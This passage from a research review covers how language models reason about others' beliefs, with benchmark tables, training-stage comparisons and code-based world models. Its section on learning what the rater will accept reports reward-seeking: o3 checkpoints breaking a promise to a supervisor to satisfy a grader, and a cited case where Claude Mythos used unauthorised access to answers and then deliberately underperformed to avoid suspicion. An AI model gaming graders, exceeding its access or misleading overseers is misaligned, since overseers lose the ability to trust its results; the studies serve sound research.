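A model can also fail to use what it knows about a person when it only has to answer another question. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, collected 1,147 two-sentence stories that language models had written and people had checked. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three separate questions:

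- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

Nobody can see through a Pringles can, so Mary doesn't know what is inside. She will therefore pay for it, and paying is reasonable. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
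|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 50% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 67% | 25% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 84% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97% | 74% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 64% | 40% |

A score of 15% is too low to come from guessing. GPT-4o called most of these actions unreasonable, as they would be if the person had known what the reader knows. The question is a little ambiguous, since a model might take it to ask whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea. But this ambiguity doesn't explain the poor predictions of what people would do, and Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than models do.

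The models could often produce the information they needed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% for predicting behaviour and from 25% to 84% for judging it when the prompt included the model's own answer about what the person knew. GPT-4o improved too, but still judged only 42% of the actions correctly.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped less. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned at some length that the neighbour would put safety first, keep away and call animal control, without addressing whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

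The researchers added GPT-5, released in August 2025, after the original 2024 study. It was almost perfect at saying what people knew, but a year of progress had not closed this gap.

### Giving Olivia a false belief

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) reverses the Sally and Anne test so that the model plays Anne. The model receives a list of things that must be true at the end, including what certain characters believe. It can move people and objects between rooms, put objects into containers or take them out, and change an object's properties, such as a laptop's charge. It cannot tell the characters anything, but they go where it sends them and believe what they see.

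One task has three goals: Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, Olivia is in the cafeteria, and the laptop is in reception. This plan achieves them:

| Step | Where the laptop is | Where Olivia is | Where Olivia thinks the laptop is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room | break room | break room | break room |
| Send Olivia to the cafeteria | break room | cafeteria | break room |
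| Take the laptop to reception | reception | cafeteria | break room |

The order matters. If the laptop leaves before Olivia does, she sees it go and the plan fails.

In the question-answering version, the model reads a story that ends in the same state. It then has to say where Olivia is, where the laptop is and where Olivia thinks the laptop is, and it passes only if every answer is right.

The researchers set each of 120 such problems in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, for a total of 600 tasks. Harder ones combine up to three goals like Olivia's or involve one character's beliefs about another's beliefs. In 440 tasks somebody has to end up with a false belief, and in the other 160 all the beliefs are true. Forty people split the tasks, each doing 15.

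| | True beliefs, acting | False beliefs, acting | False beliefs, answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | 89% | 55% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | under 1% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |

GPT-5 succeeded on 82% of all the tasks and people on 64%. No other model beat the people, and GPT-5's lead came entirely from the false-belief tasks.

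Success on the true-belief tasks is little evidence that a model reasons about beliefs. The two Haiku models did about as well as GPT-5 on these tasks but solved almost none of the false-belief tasks. A character who watches what happens usually ends up with true beliefs, so a model can often succeed by arranging the rooms correctly without considering what anyone thinks.

Slater and colleagues find it encouraging that models are better at producing true beliefs in others than false ones, because deception is the more worrying use of this skill. But the difference was smallest for GPT-5, the most capable model, at 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for people.

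Three of the models in the table (Sonnet, Opus and Gemini) show the gap one would expect from Riemer and colleagues' argument. They got more than 80% of the false-belief tasks right when these were posed as questions, but carried out fewer than half of them. GPT-5 did equally well at both, within the margin of error, but often succeeded on different tasks. It carried out 74 tasks whose questions it got wrong, and correctly answered the questions for 62 tasks that it could not carry out. Its chance of failing to carry out a task rose only from 20% to 27% when it failed the matching questions. This may be partly because a model can choose a simple plan when it acts, but has to follow whatever story it is given when it answers questions. Still, GPT-5's results on the questions were a poor guide to which tasks it could carry out.

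GPT-5's success rate also varied more between the five places than people's did, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with 1 for people. Robust reasoning shouldn't depend on whether the laptop is in a hospital or a hotel. But the evidence for a real difference is weak, because with 120 tasks in each place, chance would typically produce a standard deviation of about 4 points.

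The comparison with people is also limited because people dragged pictures around a screen, while the models worked in text. In a pilot, people did unexpectedly badly with a text version, so some failures in text may be due to the interface. The characters also never refuse an order, wander off or get suspicious.

### Persuading someone whose views are unknown

Olivia's beliefs depended entirely on what the model let her see, so it never had to find out what she already thought. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game that does require finding out what the other player thinks. A persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals. Suppose the proposals are about AI policy and the persuader wants the target to choose A. The target dislikes fast development, likes public trust and is leaning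 towards C, but knows only some of the proposals' effects.

The target is a simple bot that always picks the best proposal given what it knows. It answers questions about its knowledge and preferences but never volunteers information. If the persuader reveals that proposal A would slow development and proposal C would speed it up, the target switches to A. If the persuader adds that proposal B would slow development and also increase public trust, the target chooses B. The persuader cannot lie, and revealing either nothing or everything fails.

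Moore and colleagues tested people and OpenAI's o1-preview as persuaders in two versions of a game. When the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted, o1-preview won 78% of games and people won 22%. When the persuader had to ask for this information, people won 29% and o1-preview did about 11 points worse, which was not reliably better than the 10% the researchers allowed for chance.

The main reason was that models asked too few questions. They asked about everything the target knew and wanted in at most 23% of games, compared with about 40% for people. On its first turn, o1-preview typically revealed two or more facts, while people usually revealed none or one. Hinting that it could ask about preferences didn't solve the problem. But when the researchers made it choose between asking and revealing on every turn, it won 80% of games. That figure comes from only 20 games, but it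 suggests that o1-preview could use the answers and just didn't ask for them on its own.

A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from April 2025. The model won 65% of games when it could see the target's views and 6% when it had to ask. It asked nearly five questions a game but also revealed more than five facts, about twice as many as people did. The failure could come from weak planning over several turns or from a mismatch with the unhelpful bot that played the target, as the researchers acknowledge, rather than from a poor model of the target.

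The results were different when people played the target, with assigned preferences. o3 won 51% of the 43 games in which it could not see their views, and human persuaders won 34% of 44 games, a difference that could be due to chance. o3 almost stopped asking questions, averaging 0.4 a game, and the same messages would have won over the bot in only 2% of games. Human targets volunteer what they care about, and may go along with the persuader when they have nothing to lose. A model can therefore be good at persuading people without finding out much about what they think or want.

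These studies suggest that models are getting better at acting on what they know about another person when the task draws attention to that person's mind. GPT-5 could plan around beliefs that were written into its instructions, and o1-preview played well once it could see the target's wishes. But GPT-5 misjudged most people in Mary's position, where the question doesn't mention what she knows, and o3 was no better than o1-preview at the harder version of the game, in which it had to ask. An assistant that has to infer what its user wants is usually in a situation like these last two tasks, because users seldom list their beliefs and goals. None of the studies includes a model released after September 2025, so newer ones may have improved.

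## What model size, human feedback and reasoning training each contribute

Most models that researchers test on reasoning about others' beliefs have been through every stage of training, so a high score doesn't show which stage produced it. To find out, researchers compare models of different sizes, or the same model before and after a stage.

There is good reason to expect human feedback to matter for theory of mind. Conversation rewards people who consider what their listeners know, because they are better understood. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, Van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) suggested that feedback similarly rewards language models for answers that take account of the other person and the context. The study compared 11 models with children aged 7 to 10. GPT models with instruction tuning (further training on demonstrations and usually on preferences) often beat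 the children, while base models mostly failed. But these were different models, which may also have differed in size and data, so tuning may not explain the whole gap.

If the hypothesis is right, human feedback, which Collins and colleagues consider insufficient, is what teaches models to take another person's perspective.

### Bigger models and the word "thinks"

Members of the same team later tested the idea more closely in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026). They gave 17 open-weight models the 192 passages by Trott and colleagues, half of which are true-belief controls. In one story, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study, either while he watches or without him seeing. The passage ends with "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the", and the model fills in the place.

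Larger models did better overall because they did better on the false-belief stories, though they did worse on the true-belief stories. The table gives the accuracy of four sizes of OLMo 2, an open model whose published training data did not contain the passages. All four are base models that had received no feedback. "B" stands for billions of weights.

| Story and final sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
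|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |

When the prompt contains the word "thinks", the 13B model nearly always names the place where Ed first left the keys, whether or not he saw Seana move them, so someone who tested it without the controls would report 94% accuracy.

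Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that size does not strictly improve theory of mind, since a model that has it should do equally well on both kinds of story. The "goes to get" rows suggest a more favourable reading. The 7B model almost always names the place where the keys really are, while the 32B model gets most stories of both kinds right. The 32B model averages 79% over the two kinds, compared with 51% for the smallest model. With "thinks", the average rises only from 52% to 67%. So larger models seem to get better at tracking what Ed saw, but much of the improvement is obscured when the test uses "thinks". This supports the prediction view, since these models had only learned to predict text, but the evidence comes from one family of models and 12 stories.

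The ability also appears late in training. The 7B model passed 80% on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens, but it needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the false-belief stories, and its scores on them kept fluctuating after that. This fits Mahowald and colleagues' distinction between knowing a language's rules and being able to use the language.

The proposed cause of the imbalance is how people use the word "thinks". A writer who knows that the keys are in the study, and that Ed knows it too, would normally write "Ed knows". Writing "Ed thinks" suggests that he is wrong or that the writer isn't sure. A model trained on a lot of text can learn this cue and give it too much weight.

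Suppose a model tracks the story only loosely, so that the events make the study four times as likely as the hall. If "thinks" is eight times as common when someone is mistaken, the odds become two to one in favour of the hall. A model that fully took into account that Ed watched Seana might start at a thousand to one in favour of the study, and the word would not change its answer. On this account, the model has learned something true about how people describe minds, but it tracks the story too weakly for the events to outweigh the word.

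*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, which tested 41 open models on these passages, finds that people, like the models, attribute false beliefs more readily after "thinks". The size of the effect in people falls within the range found in the models, so people could in principle learn it from language alone.

Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move, and all of them responded less strongly than people did. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with about 83% for people. Models with ten times as many parameters were about 8 percentage points more accurate. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning had a significant effect.

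To test whether the word "thinks" itself drives the answers, Kouwenhoven and colleagues altered the internal activity of the instruction-tuned 7B model. They recorded how the activity differed between the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions of 11 stories, then added that difference while the model read the twelfth. When the twelfth story ended with "goes to get", the model did better if Ed's belief was false and worse if it was true, as if the sentence had said "thinks". Subtracting the difference had the opposite effect.

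The test shows that the model carries the word's effect in a form that transfers between stories, but not how the model acquired it. To find that out, researchers would have to train a model on text without stories like the Sally and Anne one.

### What instruction tuning and reasoning training change

Instruction tuning reduced the imbalance somewhat. In the analysis of all 17 models, the tuned versions did better overall than the base models, and their performance dropped less on false-belief stories that didn't use the word "thinks". This is consistent with the cooperation hypothesis, but the effect is small.

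The 41-model study found no reliable benefit, perhaps because it measured average accuracy. In OLMo 2, training on demonstrations and preferences helped the smaller models with false beliefs but did little for true beliefs, and it made the 32B model clearly worse at true beliefs. Such gains and losses partly cancel out in an average. OLMo 2 is a weak test of *human* feedback, because its demonstrations are a version of the Tülu 3 data, most of which came from other language models.

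Reasoning training enlarged the imbalance. Reasoning versions beat base models overall, but did worse on false-belief stories without "thinks" and on true-belief stories. Kouwenhoven and colleagues infer that this training specialises models in one kind of question at the expense of others. But they had reasoning versions of only two model families, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. They also scored the probability of the next word, so the models apparently could not write out any reasoning first. The result is therefore evidence of how the training changes a model's immediate answers, but only weak evidence of what reasoning can do.

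### Thinking for longer about other people

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' accuracy with and without reasoning on three tests. HiToM has up to four levels of nested belief (such as what Ann thinks Ben thinks) and includes characters who lie. ToMATO is based on conversations, and ToMBench covers many kinds of mental state. The table shows the results.

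| Models compared | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 61%, 75% | 82%, 82% | 80%, 82% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 69%, 55% | 78%, 75% | 76%, 80% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 56%, 48% | 71%, 65% | 67%, 73% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 59%, 68% | 73%, 71% | 75%, 78% |

More reasoning sometimes lowered scores. On HiToM, o3 fell from 84% at its lowest effort setting to 69% at its highest. Gong and colleagues explain that guesses about someone's thoughts can't be checked step by step the way mathematics can, so errors build up and the model may abandon a correct first answer.

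Another possible explanation is that the token limit cut off some of R1's wrong answers on HiToM. The researchers limited answers to 2,048 tokens on every model that allowed it, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, and R1's wrong answers cluster at exactly that length. When they stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of thought and made it answer, its score rose from 48% to 71%, which fits both explanations.

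The multiple-choice format also hurt the reasoning models' performance. HiToM offers as many as 15 possible locations, and the reasoning models often went through the list looking for one they could justify. Without the list, R1's score rose from 55% to 69%, while Qwen3-8B's score with reasoning off fell from 56% to 51%.

These findings seem to contradict the tests by de Haan and colleagues, in which reasoning made Claude more robust to changes in familiar stories. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* reports that on another of their tests, with up to five levels of nested mental states, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 92% without. So reasoning models do not generally fail on nested beliefs.

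Unlike Gong and colleagues, De Haan and colleagues used newer commercial models and short stories without long lists of options, and gave credit when a model corrected itself after a follow-up question. They tested only Claude both with and without reasoning, and on few questions, so their evidence that reasoning helps is weaker than Gong and colleagues' evidence that it doesn't.

The model's general ability probably matters too. In a coordination game described in *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), weaker models told to reason about others' beliefs often did so incoherently, ignoring what the prompt said each player knew. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B consistently avoided this. Still, the October survey *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that neither scaling nor adding reasoning in the usual ways reliably improves how models behave in strategic situations with others.

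The cleanest comparison keeps the model's weights fixed and changes only how long it reasons. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with everyday hints. If someone says "some students passed", listeners conclude that not all of them did, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". This inference takes a little theory of mind, since listeners have to consider why the speaker chose one word over another.

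Thinking before answering made 30 of 40 open models and GPT-5 interpret "some" or "or" more literally. In everyday use, "some" usually implies "not all". Qwen3-32B drew that conclusion 51 percentage points less often with thinking on. Qwen3-8B drew it in 36% of cases when it had to answer at once, in 52% after 128 tokens of thinking, and in 1% after it finished thinking.

The literal reading of "some" as "some and possibly all" is logically valid, but an assistant that reads "some of the tests failed" this way may misunderstand its user. Thinking doesn't always push models toward this reading, since DeepSeek-V4 drew the "not all" conclusion more often with thinking on. Thinking helped with hints that depend on the situation, such as answering "I wore gloves" when asked whether you left fingerprints. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on one set of indirect answers by 17.5 points.

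Kou and colleagues also looked for the training stage that makes models interpret language literally even when they don't reason before answering. The OLMo 3 base model drew the "not all" conclusion 76% of the time. That rate fell to 40% after training on written examples of reasoning, but was 78% after reinforcement learning on mathematics applied directly to the base model. In OLMo 3, the change therefore came from imitating reasoning, and rewarding correct answers was not enough to produce it. In Tülu 3 it came from preference training, which cut the rate from 46% to 14%, although the cooperation hypothesis would predict that such training makes models more attentive to what speakers mean. The same stage can evidently have different effects in different training recipes.

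The behavior that training rewards may matter more than whether the model reasons. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on social tasks. Another AI model judged its attempts, giving a score and written criticism that the trained model used to try again. The trained model beat GPT-5.4 on three theory-of-mind tests, including HiToM, where it scored 78% against 70%. Its HiToM score was 58% before the training, and training with scores alone raised it to 77%.

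That is a large gain for a small model, but the model had practised on the same kinds of task it was tested on. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, a 2026 conference paper, warns that simple shortcuts solve many theory-of-mind tests, so a model could learn the shortcuts instead of learning to reason. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) address the weakness seen in the story of Mary and the mouldy crisps. They trained models to write short if-then rules that link what someone perceives to what they do, which worked better than training them to reason freely. The rules also helped GPT-4o-mini, which had not been trained this way.

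### Learning what the rater will accept

A more fundamental objection to human feedback concerns what it rewards. A rater can approve of an answer only on the basis of how it looks to them. If $a$ is the share of a model's answers that are right, its approval rate is

$$P(\text{approve})=a\,P(\text{approve}\mid\text{right})+(1-a)\,P(\text{approve}\mid\text{wrong})$$

A model trained on human approval can improve its score by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Training rewards both equally, so it favours whichever is easier to learn. Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 65%. It can raise that rate to 75% by being right 70% of the time. It can also reach 75% without learning anything about the subject, by making its wrong answers convincing enough that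 raters approve 60% of them.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on human feedback can make models better at convincing people they are right without making them right more often. They trained models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then gave people only a few minutes to judge the answers. Raters who can run the code or reread the passage would be harder to mislead, but the harder the question, the more a rater has to rely on how convincing the answer seems.

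Verifiable rewards should reduce this problem, but a model can still learn what the checking program tests for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied copies of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. What developers want and what the grader rewards usually coincide, so good behaviour alone can't show which of the two a model is trying to do. The researchers therefore gave the models beliefs under which the two differed.

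Researchers trained two versions of each saved copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one version's documents, the automated grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other version's documents swap these preferences. The documents cover both because a model that read only about the grader might reasonably assume that the developers agreed with it. Each model then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

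A copy from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The same trend appeared with harmless choices of coding style. As training went on, the models increasingly chose what the grader rewarded over what users or developers wanted, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

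To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please a known party, such as users or the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified that party each time. The o3 copies are not the model OpenAI released, and safety training might have changed the result. But approval-seeking clearly doesn't come only from human feedback.

### Whether pleasing a grader takes a model of a mind

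A defender of the prediction view could argue that this objection supports it. If models learn what their raters want and act on it, training has taught them to reason about at least one other mind. The late o3 copy had been given documents describing the grader's preferences, and it applied them to a task whose instructions did not mention them. We would normally say that a person who did that had worked out what someone wants.

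However, o3's grader is a program. Its only preferences are the higher scores it gives some answers, and it has no beliefs about the world that could be false. A model can treat "the grader rewards finished tasks" as a fact about its environment, like the fact that a certain opponent always plays Rock. A model also doesn't need to represent the rater to produce convincing wrong answers. A confident tone and tidy code might persuade most people, so training would reinforce both anyway. Højmark and colleagues make the same distinction, and count a model as seeking reward only if its beliefs about the grader guide what it does.

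Better evidence comes from an incident they cite from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". To do that, it had to consider what someone unaware of the access would conclude from the score, and try to make them conclude something false. Anne would need to do the same to fool Sally on purpose. A single incident can't show that the ability is robust, but this one is hard to explain as a habit of sounding confident.

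The thought partner that Collins and colleagues describe would need a model of its user, and even a good model of the rater would not be a substitute. A rater wants to see a good answer, but a user may also have a mistaken belief that nobody has asked about, and may prefer agreement to correction.

An experiment could test whether a model trained on human approval represents what the rater knows or has only learned persuasive habits. Researchers could tell the model which half of a document the rater has read, then have it answer questions about the whole document. If the model represents what the rater knows, more of its errors should fall in the half the rater hasn't read. If it has only learned habits, the distribution of its errors shouldn't depend on which half the rater has read.

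## Language models that write world models as programs and search them

A language model can write a model of the world as a program that a person can read, as Tenenbaum's school proposes. None of the training stages described so far produces a readable world model. As long as the program is correct, the language model doesn't have to reason robustly at every step.

Some of these systems write probabilistic programs to weigh evidence. Others write simulators in ordinary code and search them for a good action. Both are versions of the hybrid that Collins and colleagues recommend, so their results help show whether an explicit model adds anything that a foundation model lacks.

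### From sentences to a probabilistic program

In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong and colleagues use the language model only as a translator. It turns background knowledge into definitions, observations into conditions and questions into queries, and a separate inference engine computes the probabilities. A very small tug-of-war contest might look like this:

| Sentence | Line of the program |
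|---|---|
| Half of all players are strong and half are weak. | `strong(player) = true with probability 0.5` |
| The stronger player wins, and equal players are evenly matched. | `winner(a, b) = the stronger of the two; if equal, either with probability 0.5` |
| Ann beat Bob. | `condition: winner(Ann, Bob) is Ann` |
| Is Ann strong? | `query: strong(Ann)` |

The inference engine does the remaining calculation without the language model. For each of the four possible combinations of Ann and Bob, it multiplies the prior probability of 0.25 by the chance that Ann would win given that combination.

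| Ann | Bob | Prior × chance that Ann beats Bob | × chance that Bob beats Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | strong | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.125 × 0.75 = 0.094 |
| strong | weak | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.063 |
| weak | strong | 0.25 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| weak | weak | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.125 × 0.25 = 0.031 |
| Total | | 0.5 | 0.188 |

After the first match, the probability that Ann is strong is the share of the total in the two rows where she is strong:

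$$P(\text{Ann strong}\mid\text{Ann beat Bob})=\frac{0.125+0.25}{0.5}=0.75$$

Then someone adds that Bob beat Cy. Cy is equally likely to be strong or weak, so a strong Bob would win with probability $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times1=0.75$ and a weak Bob with probability $0.5\times0+0.5\times0.5=0.25$. These are the numbers in the last column, and they give

$$P(\text{Ann strong}\mid\text{both results})=\frac{0.094+0.063}{0.188}=0.83$$

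Ann didn't play in the second match, but it makes Bob look stronger (his probability rises from 0.25 to 0.50), which makes Ann look stronger too because she beat him. The language model only had to translate one more sentence. A language model that answered directly would have to make that inference itself and keep its answers about Ann, Bob and Cy consistent.

Wong and colleagues sketched the same method for family trees, objects on a table and people with plans, adding a physics simulator or a planner where needed. These were small illustrations of a proposal, and the sentences supplied most of the structure the programs needed.

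### A new program for every story

Ordinary stories leave most of that structure out. A remark that Ness has just had an energy drink doesn't tell a program what energy drinks do. The Model Synthesis Architecture, which Wong and colleagues presented in 2025, fills such gaps by having a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a new program for each story in stages:

1. The language model translates the observations and questions into lines of code. These lines can use functions that don't exist yet, such as one for whether Kay pulled a muscle in the first match.
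2. It writes out the relevant background knowledge in English and lists which variables depend on which. It does this eight times, scores the results in response to another prompt, and passes on the best one.
3. It writes a program that defines all the missing functions. The system accepts the first program that runs.
4. An inference engine runs the program many times and discards the runs that contradict the observations.

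The language model wrote rules that multiply an athlete's pull by 1.3 for the energy drink and by 0.7 for Kay's pulled muscle. Both numbers are guesses, and the system has no data to check them against.

To test the architecture, Wong and colleagues wrote stories about tug-of-war, canoe races and the biathlon. People and models judged how strong each athlete was, how hard they had tried in a particular match (or, in the biathlon, how well they had shot), and who would win the next match. When the language model wrote a program for one sport, its prompt contained worked examples only about other subjects, mostly other sports.

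The stories gave participants less help in each successive experiment. In the first, with 78 people, the stories explained how strength and effort decide a match. In the second, with 80 people, they only named these factors. In the third, 20 people judged stories to which other participants had added their own remarks, such as the one about Kay's muscle.

In all three experiments, the programs' average judgements generally agreed with people's about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. Llama on its own matched people's judgements less closely overall, whether it answered directly or reasoned step by step, and the gap was largest in the third experiment. In the biathlon the two approaches did about equally well. Llama on its own often gave upsets too much weight. After a single surprising loss, it might rate an athlete who usually won below the one who usually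 lost. In the programs, a lack of effort that day could explain the loss.

The third experiment is the most interesting, but it used only nine stories. Wong and colleagues chose the added remarks from a set of 81, keeping those about one athlete and one event or trait. Such remarks are easier to add to a program than one about rain that affects everybody. The experiment also measured how closely answers matched people's, rather than how accurate they were. Llama 3.1 came out before the first reasoning models. The result therefore supports the narrow reading of the claim by Collins and colleagues, because a model of the older kind could find the relevant facts but was worse at combining them. Wong and colleagues expect reasoning models to do better at these tasks unaided and to write better programs.

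Later work separates the language model and the program less sharply. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought (2026)* treats ordinary Python written by a language model as a probabilistic program, which removes the need for a specialised language. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models (2026)* takes the reverse approach and trains Llama 3 8B on data generated with probabilistic programs. If that approach generalises widely, a model might need the explicit programs only during training.

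### Simulators in ordinary code

Choosing an action also requires knowing what each possible action would lead to. A code world model is a program that computes this. According to *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models (2026)*, a code world model for a game needs functions that list the legal moves, return the position after a move, identify whose turn it is, and report the score and what each player can see. The language model writes these functions once, and the code then computes every step, so the same move in the same position always has the same result, and a person can replay it.

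WorldCoder (2024) writes its simulator from experience. It acts in an environment, has a language model write Python code that would explain what happened, and has the code revised when its predictions don't match a recorded outcome. According to *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), WorldCoder keeps a tree of candidate programs, draws a random number for each, and revises the program with the highest number. Programs that explain more of the record tend to get higher numbers, and those already revised many times tend to get lower ones, so it mostly revises good candidates but sometimes returns to neglected ones. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a different search over programs and reports results at least as good as WorldCoder's. It also warns that code often fails to cover everything that can happen in an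 environment.

In PoE-World (2025), Piriyakulkij and colleagues had a language model write many small programs instead of one large one. Each describes one regularity, such as a ball bouncing off a paddle, and has a weight $w_i$ learned from observations. The system multiplies their predictions for the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)\propto\prod_i P_i(s'\mid s,a)^{w_i}$$

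Suppose one rule gives the ball a 0.7 chance of flying on and a 0.3 chance of bouncing, while a rule about paddles gives 0.1 and 0.9. With both weights at 1, the products are 0.07 and 0.27, so the probability of a bounce is 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. Combining rules this way allows for uncertainty, and a new observation can change one rule without changing the others. The test cases were two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

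Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind use code world models to play board and card games against an opponent. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a simulator for each game from its written rules and records of five playthroughs. The system then tests the simulator on every recorded move, checking whether it produces the position that followed. When a test fails, the system sends the error message to Gemini, which corrects the code. This repeats until every test passes or Gemini has used up 500 calls.

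The finished program then serves as a practice board. Before each real move, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search plays 1,000 simulated continuations on it and keeps count of which moves led to wins. To decide which move to try next, the usual rule adds a bonus for moves that it has seldom tried:

$$\text{score}(a)=\frac{\text{wins after }a}{n_a}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}}$$

$n_a$ is the number of times it has tried move $a$, $N$ is the total number of tries, and $c$ is a constant, often 1.41. If move A has won 6 of 10 tries and move B 1 of 2, A scores 1.30 and B scores 2.07, so the search tries B next. As tries add up, the bonuses matter less and the search concentrates on the moves that win.

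Card games are harder because a player can't see the other hands. Gemini therefore also writes a function that guesses a hidden history of the game, and the tests check that running the guess through the simulator reproduces what the player saw. A function that passes makes guesses that are possible, but it may make them with the wrong probabilities. In a game with only a jack, a queen and a king, a player who holds the king knows that the opponent has one of the other two. A function that always guessed the queen would pass every test, although the jack is just as likely. A probabilistic program would give each card a probability of one half.

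### Against the same language model playing directly

Lehrach and colleagues had their system play against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the same rules and five records but chose its own moves. The table combines the 100 games in which the system moved first with the 100 in which it moved second. The researchers invented the four games marked "new", so the rules could not have been in Gemini's training data.

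| Game | Program and search won | Wins because Gemini forfeited | Gemini won | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 0 | 0 | 195 |
| Larger tic-tac-toe (new) | 182 | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| Chess variant (new) | 200 | 189 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadranto, hidden information (new) | 166 | 16 | 26 | 8 |
| Hand of War, hidden information (new) | 68 | 16 | 118 | 14 |

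A player forfeits by attempting an illegal move or failing to produce a valid one in time, and the organisers didn't tell players which moves were legal. The perfect records in backgammon and the chess variant therefore mostly show that Gemini had trouble finding legal moves. That is a weakness in keeping track of a game, but a list of legal moves might have fixed much of it, and the games provide little evidence about which side planned better.

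Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe are better evidence, because Gemini seldom or never forfeited and still lost heavily. It understood the rules well enough to write a program that searched about as well as the official code, but it didn't look far enough ahead when it played directly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) found the same with newer and smaller models. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5 nano wrote programs for Connect Four that won 29 and 30 of 30 games against the same models playing directly, and illegal moves accounted for at most two of those wins.

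Two card games show the limits of this approach. In Hand of War, the system lost more often than it won, and 50 of its 118 losses were forfeits. In gin rummy, which has elaborate scoring, the program was correct on only about three quarters of the test moves after all 500 calls. It still beat Gemini, because Gemini forfeited nearly every game. The program forfeited 94% of its games against search that used the correct code.

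### How a wrong program fails

The small tug-of-war shows how little there may be to see when a program is wrong. Suppose the story also says that Bob hurt his shoulder after beating Cy and before facing Ann, and that an injured player pulls like a weak one. Ann would then certainly have won if she is strong, and would have had an even chance if she is weak. Bob's earlier win no longer tells us anything about her:

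$$P(\text{Ann strong})=\frac{0.5\times1}{0.5\times1+0.5\times0.5}=0.67$$

A program without a variable for injuries still outputs 0.83. If the language model instead mistranslates "Bob beat Cy" as a win for Cy, the program outputs 0.70. The program doesn't crash or report more uncertainty than usual in either case, but a person can find the mistake by reading the code.

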